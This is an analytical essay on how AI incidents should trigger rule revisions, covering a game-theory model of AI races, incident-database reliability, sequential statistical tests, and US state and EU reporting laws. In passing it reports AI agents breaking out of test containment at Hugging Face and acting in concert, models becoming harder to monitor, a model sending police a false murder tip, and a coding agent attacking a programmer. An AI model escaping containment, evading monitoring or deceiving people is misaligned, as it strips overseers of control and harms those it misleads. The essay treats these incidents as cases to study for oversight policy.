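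Others see the breach as a precursor, an event that exposes a route to much greater harm. Agents got past barriers that their developers had built to contain them, and similar incidents occurred at several companies. Hundreds of agents also acted together. Copies of one model are likely to have the same faults, so they may fail together, as Fukushima's backup generators did. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, the next precursor may be harder to spot.

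The second reading fits the evidence better. Before 2026 nobody had much experience of agents capable of doing this, so even one breach should change estimates a good deal. The breach and the British count are more informative together than either would have been alone, because the count makes it hard to dismiss the breach as a freak event, at least under permissive conditions, and the breach shows what such behaviour can lead to when many agents are involved.

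The responses were also modest. Companies can end a pause, and agencies can revise voluntary advice. If the danger turns out to be small, the main harm will be some weeks of delay and a lot of paperwork. It would be easier to argue that governments did too little than that they overreacted. OpenAI had already paused training and strengthened its controls before its September incident, and most of the measures that followed still depend on what companies choose to test and disclose.

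The British result did lead to changes at the institute, which had described stronger network isolation, real-time monitoring and safer test design by 1 October. We can't know whether the count would have led anyone else to act without the breach, because the institute published it two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when the whole industry was already paying attention.

### Can a warning slow a race?

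Tan (2026) uses game theory in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* to argue that a limited disaster will not by itself slow a race between AI developers. Many people who worry about AI expect such a disaster to make developers more careful.

Two players are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the player who deploys first, the leader, wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, including the one who held back. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

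- leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Each player deploys if leading is better than following. The catastrophe cancels out because it appears in both payoffs, so the player deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π. But the leader's expected value from deploying is positive only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Between these two thresholds, both players would race to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

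Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 100. A warning then leads both players to believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad.

| Situation | Players deploy once the prize exceeds | Leader expects to gain only if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| After the warning | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| After it, if the leader also pays 50 for a catastrophe | 25 | 75 |
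| After it, if the follower gets a quarter of the prize | 25 | 83 |

The warning lowers the expected payoff of deployment but doesn't make either player wait longer. A private penalty or a shared prize does, because it affects the leader and the follower differently, but in this example neither is large enough to close the gap between private and social interests. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be twice *D* to align those interests in a winner-takes-all race, and concedes that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe.

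A warning can even speed up the race. If each player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent, each has an additional reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as *D* increases. In the example, the warning lowers the threshold from 6.25 to zero, so both would deploy for any prize.

These results assume that a warning changes players' estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. The incidents of 2026 mainly suggested that developers are more likely to lose control than previously thought, which lowers π, and π doesn't cancel out. If the warning also cut both players' estimates of π from 0.8 to 0.6, the deployment threshold would rise from 12.5 to about 16.7. It would rise because a player is less likely to win a usable prize, not because anyone fears the catastrophe more. So by Tan's formula, a warning can slow the race somewhat.

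The winner-takes-all assumption matters more. AI companies have so far released similar models within months of each other and shared the market, so the runner-up has good reason to wait. Tan also cites a RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable if the players choose it before the race begins.

Four months of events can't test a model of a final race to general AI, but they bear on the broader claim about warnings. OpenAI held back training and a finished model at some disadvantage to itself, which is more restraint than a strict reading of the model predicts. But it restarted its largest run within weeks and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Companies made no binding agreement to slow down together. Tan thinks penalties and profit sharing would make a warning effective, but the September accord imposes no penalties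 and nobody has to share profits.

The other two areas give better evidence about the effect of penalties. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to teenagers while families were suing it. Cruise stopped running driverless cars in San Francisco because California took away its permits. Waymo knew about the same crash but kept its permits, and it continued to expand.

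## How can accumulated data trigger a revision?

Companies and governments have mostly tightened AI rules after a case that reached the news. To act on accumulated data, an authority would first need a count of harmful events. Several public databases collect reports of AI failures, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they contain only cases that somebody published or volunteered. The databases could still be useful if the number of cases they contain rose and fell with the number they miss. Researchers can check this for driverless cars.

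### News reports and real collisions

California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection of cases from the news. The database held 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025, based on 565 reports.

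The monthly number of incidents in the database was almost unrelated to the number of collisions companies reported. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between them was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a delay between a crash and its appearance in the database raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which could still be due to chance. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions.

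Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, which run from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to a harm that controls have made rare. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

These figures probably exaggerate how poorly the press covers crashes. The database includes Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising, and some crashes outside California, so it would differ from the state's records even if journalists missed nothing. Many of the collisions that companies must report are also minor. Abraham and colleagues describe the period as 85 months, although their dates span only 74. Still, a regulator who had relied on the database would have learned very little about how often these cars were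 in collisions.

### Correcting the counts

Some of the distortion is predictable, so Abraham and colleagues tried to remove it, using methods that health agencies developed for tracking epidemics.

Analysts can correct incident counts for reporting delays. Autonomous-vehicle incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the database, so recent months look safer than they were. If about half of all incidents normally reach the database within six months, an analyst can double the count for a month that ended six months ago.

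Incident counts also need to be adjusted for exposure, which here means miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while companies drove more miles, so the rate per mile fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the amount of driving, not worse safety, explains the number of incidents. The fall is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a trend that strong more than a quarter of the time, so it is safer to conclude only that the data show no rise in risk.

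The remaining correction is for media attention. The analyst measures how closely incident counts follow Google searches for the subject and removes the variation that matches the searches. This can remove too much, because people also search for a harm more when it becomes more common.

The corrections changed the results most for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, with very few before 2023. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from how many users had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count did, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

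A year's warning would be valuable, but this result is shaky. Bookmarks measure programmers' interest, which may have little to do with how many fakes are in circulation. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both first appeared in 2023. They kept finding the same jump when they varied their model's settings, but that doesn't show that bookmarks were the right measure.

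Their classification rules also put deepfakes since 2022 in the phase for harms that controls are containing. They overrode the rules and called the harm uncontained, because nobody had shown that any measure reduced it for long. The override was sensible, but it required human judgment. They conclude that automatic triggers won't work on counts like these, and that expert panels should declare which phase a harm has reached, using the corrected figures as one source of information.

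To show how a panel might work, they read the reports on driverless cars and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these were changes in how much companies drove, not in how dangerous each mile was. They already knew the history, so the exercise can't show that a panel would have spotted the changes at the time. Experts' declarations can also sound more certain than they are. In early 2026 a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed the claim to a study.

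Their scepticism about automatic triggers is justified for news reports, but not for complete records like California's, where an authority knows both the number of events and the exposure.

### A test that runs as events arrive

An authority with good records still has to decide when to check them. If it waits for a yearly review, a new danger can do months of damage. But if it runs an ordinary statistical test after every event, it will eventually raise an alarm about a safe system, because a run of bad events can happen by chance.

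The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War, when factories needed to inspect munitions as they came off the line. His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the record each time something happens. Suppose the parties to an AI specification tolerate 2 serious events per million hours of use, and want to know if the rate has doubled to 4. If events are independent, the probability of *n* events in *t* million hours at rate *r* is proportional to *r*ⁿe^(−*rt*). Dividing the probability under the doubled rate by the probability under the tolerated rate gives 2ⁿe^(−2*t*). The logarithm of this ratio is a running score:

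score = 0.693*n* − 2*t*

Each event adds ln 2, or 0.693, and each million hours of use subtracts 2.

The authority chooses its error rates in advance. Suppose it accepts a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing a real doubling. Wald's formula then puts the alarm threshold at a score of ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.50. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.99), or −2.29, the authority accepts that the rate has not doubled. It keeps monitoring while the score is between these two thresholds.

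| Million hours of use | Average events at the tolerated rate | Average events at the doubled rate | All-clear | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Not yet possible | 10 or more |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 or fewer | 13 or more |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 11 or fewer | 21 or more |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 25 or fewer | 36 or more |

After 5 million hours, 21 events give a score of 4.56, which is just over the line. Twenty give 3.86, and the authority waits.

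The authority can check the data constantly, and the chance of a false alarm will stay near 1 percent. If the rate is still 2, the ratio of the two probabilities averages exactly 1 however long the authority watches. A quantity that is never negative and always averages 1 can reach 90 in at most one case out of 90. On average, the test takes about 5 million hours to detect a doubling and about 3.6 million to clear a system still at the tolerated rate.

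After an all-clear, the authority should restart the test with the score at zero. Otherwise, a long safe period could lower the score so far that the alarm would be slow to detect a later increase in the rate. After 20 million hours at the tolerated rate, the score would average about −12, and if the rate then doubled, the alarm would take roughly 22 million hours to sound. However, each new test brings another 1 percent chance of a false alarm, which in this example means about one false alarm per 360 million hours.

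Publicity has no effect on the score. Suppose the twentieth event is a widely reported scandal and the twenty-first, an hour later, is a log entry that nobody outside the company has read. Each adds 0.693 to the score, and the log entry sets off the alarm. The gamma rule for revising an estimate after an accident also gives no weight to publicity. An authority that cares about severity as well as frequency would have to run a separate test for the worst events.

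### Two British scandals

The method can be tried on real data from medicine. Heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary had poor results for years, and a public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical hospital. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients before police arrested him in 1998.

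*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied Wald's test to both cases, after adjusting it because some patients are much more likely to die than others. In a test for doubled odds of death, a patient with a 2 percent risk adds 0.67 to the score by dying and subtracts 0.02 by surviving. For a patient with a 30 percent risk, death adds 0.43 and survival subtracts 0.26. This keeps surgeons from looking dangerous just because they take on difficult cases. An authority could weight AI use in the same way, since an hour of an agent using the internet carries more risk than an hour of recipe suggestions.

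Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the national register of heart surgery for 1991 came out. The hospital kept performing the operations until 1995. For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the deaths used for comparison. The test raised no alarm about a team of London heart surgeons.

The twelve-year spread for Shipman shows how much the detection date depends on the baseline. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, emphasise the earlier date, just before he killed his 65th victim. About 150 of his confirmed victims died after that. But Spiegelhalter and Best add that he was detectable only in theory, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors.

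They also describe a search by researchers at Imperial College London for other doctors like him. Of 1,009 family doctors, 12 crossed the alarm line between 1993 and 1999. One was Shipman, and the other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At that rate, monitoring all 27,000 or so family doctors in England and Wales would have set off more than 300 alarms, nearly all about innocent people. Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that an alarm should start a careful inquiry and never be treated as proof of guilt.

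Later evidence from Massachusetts is more encouraging about false alarms. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) ran the same kind of test on 23,020 heart bypass operations, grouped into 83 cases, each covering one hospital's results for one year. State officials had identified five cases with unusually high mortality. The test found all five and raised one false alarm. Officials had taken more than two years to publish the first warning about the worst hospital, whereas the test can run as soon as each result arrives. Matheny and colleagues judged the test against the state's own statistics, so they showed that it reaches the same conclusions sooner but did not show that those conclusions were right. The test also depended on a law that makes every hospital report every operation.

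### Learning from complaints

AI companies have no such duty in most places, so an authority may have only the complaints that users choose to send. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows that complaints can still reveal whether a system harms one group more than others, if the authority knows who uses the system.

The method compares a group's share of complaints with its share of users. Some groups complain more readily than others, so the authority has to assume a limit on this difference. Suppose no group files more than 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average. If a group's share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of users, it must be suffering harm at no less than 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average rate.

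One test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that each new complaint will come from a given group. If the group isn't over-represented, she can't expect to make money, so a large fortune is strong evidence that it is. With 29 groups and a 10 percent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags the group when she has £290.

Dai and colleagues ran this test on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of these reports. On 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29. Studies published later in 2021 and in 2022 confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But Dai and colleagues searched only for reports that mentioned myocarditis, so somebody already had to suspect that the vaccine affected the heart.

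They also simulated complaints from people whom American banks had refused a mortgage, using real lending data from 2019. The betting test needs far more complaints when it isn't known how readily different groups complain. When people with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, the test needed an average of 638 complaints if it assumed that every group complains equally readily, but about 16,400 if it allowed for a group that complains 1.5 times as readily as the average.

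Nobody has yet reported trying this method on complaints about AI systems. It would suit questions such as whether a chatbot's advice harms teenagers more than adults, if the company disclosed its users' ages. It can't detect a harm that grows equally for everybody, because each group's share of the complaints stays the same.

Watching many groups or many kinds of harm at once delays detection less than one might expect. If an authority ran the test from the earlier example on 100 kinds of harm and still wanted only a 1 percent chance of any false alarm, it would have to raise the alarm line from 4.50 to 9.10. Detecting a doubling would then take about 10 million hours instead of 5 million.

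### Missing reports and new models

Suppose only half of all serious events reach the authority. If that share is constant, the test still works, though it takes twice as long. A change in the share is a bigger problem. If a scandal prompts people to report everything, reports double while the danger stays the same, and the alarm will probably sound. For example, counting the agent incidents of 2026 by disclosure date would have shown a surge in September, although some happened in May.

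Companies can also hide events. If the true rate has doubled to 4 but a company leaves out more than 28 percent of events, the score falls on average and the alarm will probably never sound. A company can get the same effect without lying outright by classifying borderline events as minor or padding its total hours with idle use. An authority can make this harder by defining a serious event in advance, penalising false reports and finding a source of data the company doesn't control, such as the cameras on Austin's school buses.

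The definition must also specify what counts as one event. Counting the Hugging Face breach as one event raises the score by 0.693, while counting it as some 700 events, one for each agent, sets off the alarm at once. Treating the breach as one event fits the test better, because the formula assumes that events are independent. If events come in pairs and the authority counts both events in each pair, the limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from about 1 percent to about 10 percent. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents in both of their case studies were far more clustered than this formula allows. Similar accidents can also have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions two crashes involving the same vehicle, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Counting them together may be right for deciding whether to investigate, but no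 single repair will prevent both.

If a company replaces its model after every 2 million hours of use and the authority starts a new test each time, the authority will catch a doubled rate in only about one model in ten. It could instead carry the score over from one model to the next, as long as the same limit applies to both.

The baseline should stay fixed at the agreed 2 events per million hours, not reset to each model's record. A test for doubling usually misses any increase of less than 44 percent, because the score still falls on average. If each new model caused serious events at a rate 40 percent higher than the last, each would probably pass a test against its predecessor's record, and after five replacements the rate would be more than five times the original. Against the fixed baseline, the test would probably catch the second replacement, which would cause 3.9 events per million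 hours.

An authority can look for smaller increases, but detecting a rise of 10 percent instead of a doubling would take about 80 times as much data, or nearly 400 million hours. Persistent low-level harm across a large population may need its own tolerance instead of an alarm triggered by a change.

### When one event is too many

In the example, the alarm can't sound until at least seven serious events have occurred. That is acceptable for traffic collisions but not for an event that could kill thousands of people.

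A clean record is less reassuring than it seems. If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, by which *n* trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A rate just under that is still possible. If the UK AI Security Institute had seen no unauthorised actions in its 122 test runs, the true rate could still have been about one in 40.

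Suppose people use an AI system for a billion hours a year, and the parties want at most a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in that time. The rate would have to be below one per 100 billion hours. To establish this from the record alone, they would need 300 billion hours without a catastrophe, or 300 years of use. This also assumes that the hours are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model, and that conditions never change. Conditions do change, because people keep finding new uses for AI systems and attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried.

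The authority can make a sequential test respond to a single event by choosing the two rates differently. If it compares a tolerated rate of one event per billion hours with a rate of one per million, each event adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the test statistic. A single event then always sets off the alarm, though only after the catastrophe has happened.

To get a warning in time, the authority has to count something that happens earlier and more often than a catastrophe, such as agents escaping from a test environment. Abraham and colleagues suggest that every serious incident may be preceded by less serious ones. The institute saw unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 runs, so a few hundred runs could be enough to detect a change in how often they occur. But nobody knows how many such actions to expect for each catastrophe, so the count could show that the danger was growing but not how large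 it was. Some catastrophes might also come without any earlier signs that anyone would notice. For those, the parties to a specification would have to rely on what they can establish about a system before they deploy it, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to establish this.

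## Which events trigger action under today's AI rules, and what do they miss?

An agent's escape from a test environment could be a warning sign of something much worse, yet no American law clearly requires a company to report one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to the state. But they define those incidents so narrowly that the break-ins of 2026 probably fell outside them. The laws also cover when a company must send a report in much more detail than when anyone must reconsider a rule.

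### What the state laws require

California's law came first, and the other two copy its definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

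The law counts these events as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

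A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaped its developer's or user's control; or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A model deceiving its developer is the only reportable event that requires no actual harm, and it isn't reportable if it happens in a test designed to elicit deception.

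The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final form of the state's RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it has finished investigating to report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same limit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final text in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's applied to the incidents of 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws together set a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate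 in all three.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and the other two states can impose fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. These fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents.

### Why the break-ins did not clearly count

July's breach of Hugging Face shows why Fischer and Presta found no breakout that clearly met the state definitions. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion. The remaining provision covers deception. The agents got past barriers that OpenAI had built, but that doesn't necessarily mean they deceived the company. Even if they did, the state would have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of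 catastrophe. The Anthropic model that sent a false murder tip deceived the police, but the law covers only deception of the developer.

Harm that shows up only in statistics fits these definitions even less well. If a chatbot slightly raised the suicide rate among hundreds of millions of users, it could cause far more than 50 deaths a year. But those deaths would not come from a single incident, and the chatbot would not have attacked anything or escaped anyone's control, so its developer would probably have nothing to report.

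A narrow definition lets a small state office read every report it gets, and companies don't have to guess which of their many odd conversations to report. Large developers also normally have to send the states a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An escape during training might appear in such a summary, but only if the company chose to assess that risk.

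The European Union's AI Act has broader definitions, which cover death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the harm must already have happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that this is odd in a law otherwise organised around risk.

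Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track, document and report these incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Under a Code of Practice, the first report is due in 2 to 15 days depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the limit as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act sets separate deadlines for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.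 Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists them as 15 days in general, 10 if somebody may have died and two for widespread violations or serious disruption of infrastructure.

The Code therefore sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. The European Commission says that serious incidents include such breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that its guidance isn't binding and that the Act arguably doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway.

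### Who has to reconsider the rule?

Reporting an incident to an authority doesn't oblige anyone to change the rule that failed to prevent it, and the laws treat the duty to report very differently from the duty to change rules.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Who has to reconsider the rules |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Large developers review their own frameworks every year; a state department recommends new definitions every year from 2027 |
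| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Large developers, every year; a state office recommends changes to the law every year from 2028 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Large developers, every year from 2028; a state agency recommends changes to the law every year from 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Developers that follow the Code, every year or sooner if they have reason to doubt their framework |

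In each framework in the table, a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. All three states require large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The framework must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but the company chooses the criteria and could apparently choose none.

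The states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to stop training and review its safeguards whenever an agent escaped, that promise would be a legally enforceable trigger rule. The risk of fines also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check compliance every year, which should make precise promises harder to ignore but won't make companies write them.

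Most triggers that companies have adopted are capability thresholds. Anthropic established the pattern in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and a model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly uses "critical capability levels".

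These thresholds can prompt action before anyone is hurt, which the state definitions mostly don't do. But they depend on what a model can do in a test, so a chatbot that makes a small share of its users depressed might never cross one. Crossing a threshold tightens the safeguards on that model but doesn't change the rule. The company can revise the rule, including the thresholds, whenever it likes.

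The EU's Code comes closest to requiring companies to reconsider a rule because of an event. Signatories agree to reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework is no longer adequate. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, even those involving similar models from other companies. METR (2025) outlines a framework that would satisfy the Code, with sections on what triggers a reassessment, what it should contain and what has changed since the last version. The breach in July could have obliged OpenAI's competitors to re-examine their own frameworks. But each company judges for itself whether the grounds exist and whether the reassessment calls for any change.

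State governments have weaker duties. California's Department of Technology has to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what those companies report. The agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to any part of their laws, and New York's new office can add reporting requirements itself. The state legislatures don't have to act on any of these recommendations.

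The yearly reports may also be misleading. California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027, and it could be nearly empty if no incident in 2026 met the definition. A legislator might take that as a good safety record, even though it would mean only that the definition excluded everything that went wrong.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law with a different trigger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which follows a report in Politico, describes independent evaluators who would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine a company and its models. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department if they found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a company's loss of control over its AI. The department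 would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model's release.

The bill's trigger is a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in harm, so it could apply before any harm occurred. The Tom's Hardware headline, that the bill applies only if these "are on the line", is easy to misread as meaning that the deaths must happen first. The bill also makes an evaluator, rather than the developer, responsible for reporting. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as this doesn't compromise the evaluator's independence.

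A law like this would need to say how likely the harm has to be. A one in a million chance that a model helps someone kill 51 people is a risk of more than 50 deaths, but few people would ban a useful model because of it. If the chance were one in 100, most people would probably want the release stopped. If the law doesn't set a probability, judges will have to, and they may be more easily persuaded just after a disaster. The bill would also prevent any other department or agency from ordering a company to halt a release, so a reluctant Commerce Department could block action.

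### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Whether criteria like these catch the right incidents can partly be tested. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) chose eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tried them on ten cases. The criteria came from 27 candidates in AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other fields, such as public health and finance.

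An assessor applies the criteria in order. She discards the incident if AI did not help cause it (criterion 1) or if existing law puts it out of scope (2). She escalates it at once, without waiting for evidence of harm, if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody stole a model's weights, or if the developer lost control (3). Otherwise she checks whether the incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, and if so judges them as a group (4). She then rates the type and severity of the harm on a scale up to 5 (criterion 5), and asks whether several countries will need to act to contain it (6) and whether permanent damage in one country affects others (7). Finally, she asks whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems (8).

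An incident is escalated if it causes severe harm (level 4 or 5) and spreads across borders. A less serious incident that still signals a wider risk triggers an alert, in which countries share information or offer help.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A group linked to China uses Claude for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate | Severity of the images taken together |
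| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Severity of the cases taken together |
| Russian military intelligence uses AI in influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
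| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. They also picked up the Moltbook case, in which researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was minor, but a criminal with those tokens could have done a great deal of damage.

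The results for deepfakes and chatbots are less solid than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases because of severity, and escalation on that ground requires level 4. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores up. On a strict reading, severity should not have led to escalation in either case. These are the two cases in which harm built up across a very large number of ordinary uses, so the framework may have the same weakness as the laws it was meant to improve on.

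Other results also depended on judgement. A different assessor might have decided that the developer had lost control of the coding agent and escalated the case immediately. Gomez and colleagues accept that others could classify incidents differently, and suggest that a wider group repeat the exercise. They chose ten incidents, most of them already well known, so the test can't show how often the criteria would raise false alarms over everyday complaints. It is more useful for finding gaps in the criteria than for measuring how often they miss incidents.

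### Four ways to miss harm

Gomez and colleagues trace the gaps to four features of current rules, one of which is that they wait for confirmed harm. A developer may see a model give someone instructions for a weapon but cannot tell what that person does next. The police may later find the weapon without knowing where the instructions came from. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

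The World Health Organization already has triggers like this. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify it of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. Such cases are so rare that one is strong evidence of a new danger, just as one event can set off a sequential test when the tolerated rate is close to zero. The list is short and fixed in advance, so a frightening news story about another disease doesn't create the same duty.

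SB 53's reporting rule leaves a wider gap than Gomez and colleagues describe. They write that the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The part that requires companies to report incidents omits property damage, so a company whose stolen model was used to empty bank accounts would not have to report the theft unless the losses passed $1 billion or somebody was hurt.

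Rules also miss harm when assessors judge each incident on its own. At the peak, Grok's users produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and an assessor who looked at one image would not see the scale of the problem. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, requires a firm to treat related incidents as one major incident if at least two with the same apparent root cause occur within six months and together cross the threshold. A similar rule that worked across AI companies could have linked the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models, since the same contractor ran both tests. It would need a strict definition of a shared cause, because officials could make any popular product look dangerous by grouping incidents too loosely.

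Thresholds that nobody can measure are also a problem. To know whether it must report an infringement of fundamental rights, a developer in Europe would have to list every relevant legal obligation and work out what a violation of each would look like in its data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they are so high that they exclude most serious harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. But they make the law sound weaker than it is, because a single injury is enough to require a report if a developer has lost control of its model. DORA's thresholds are lower and easier to check, such as 100,000 affected clients, a tenth of a service's users, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

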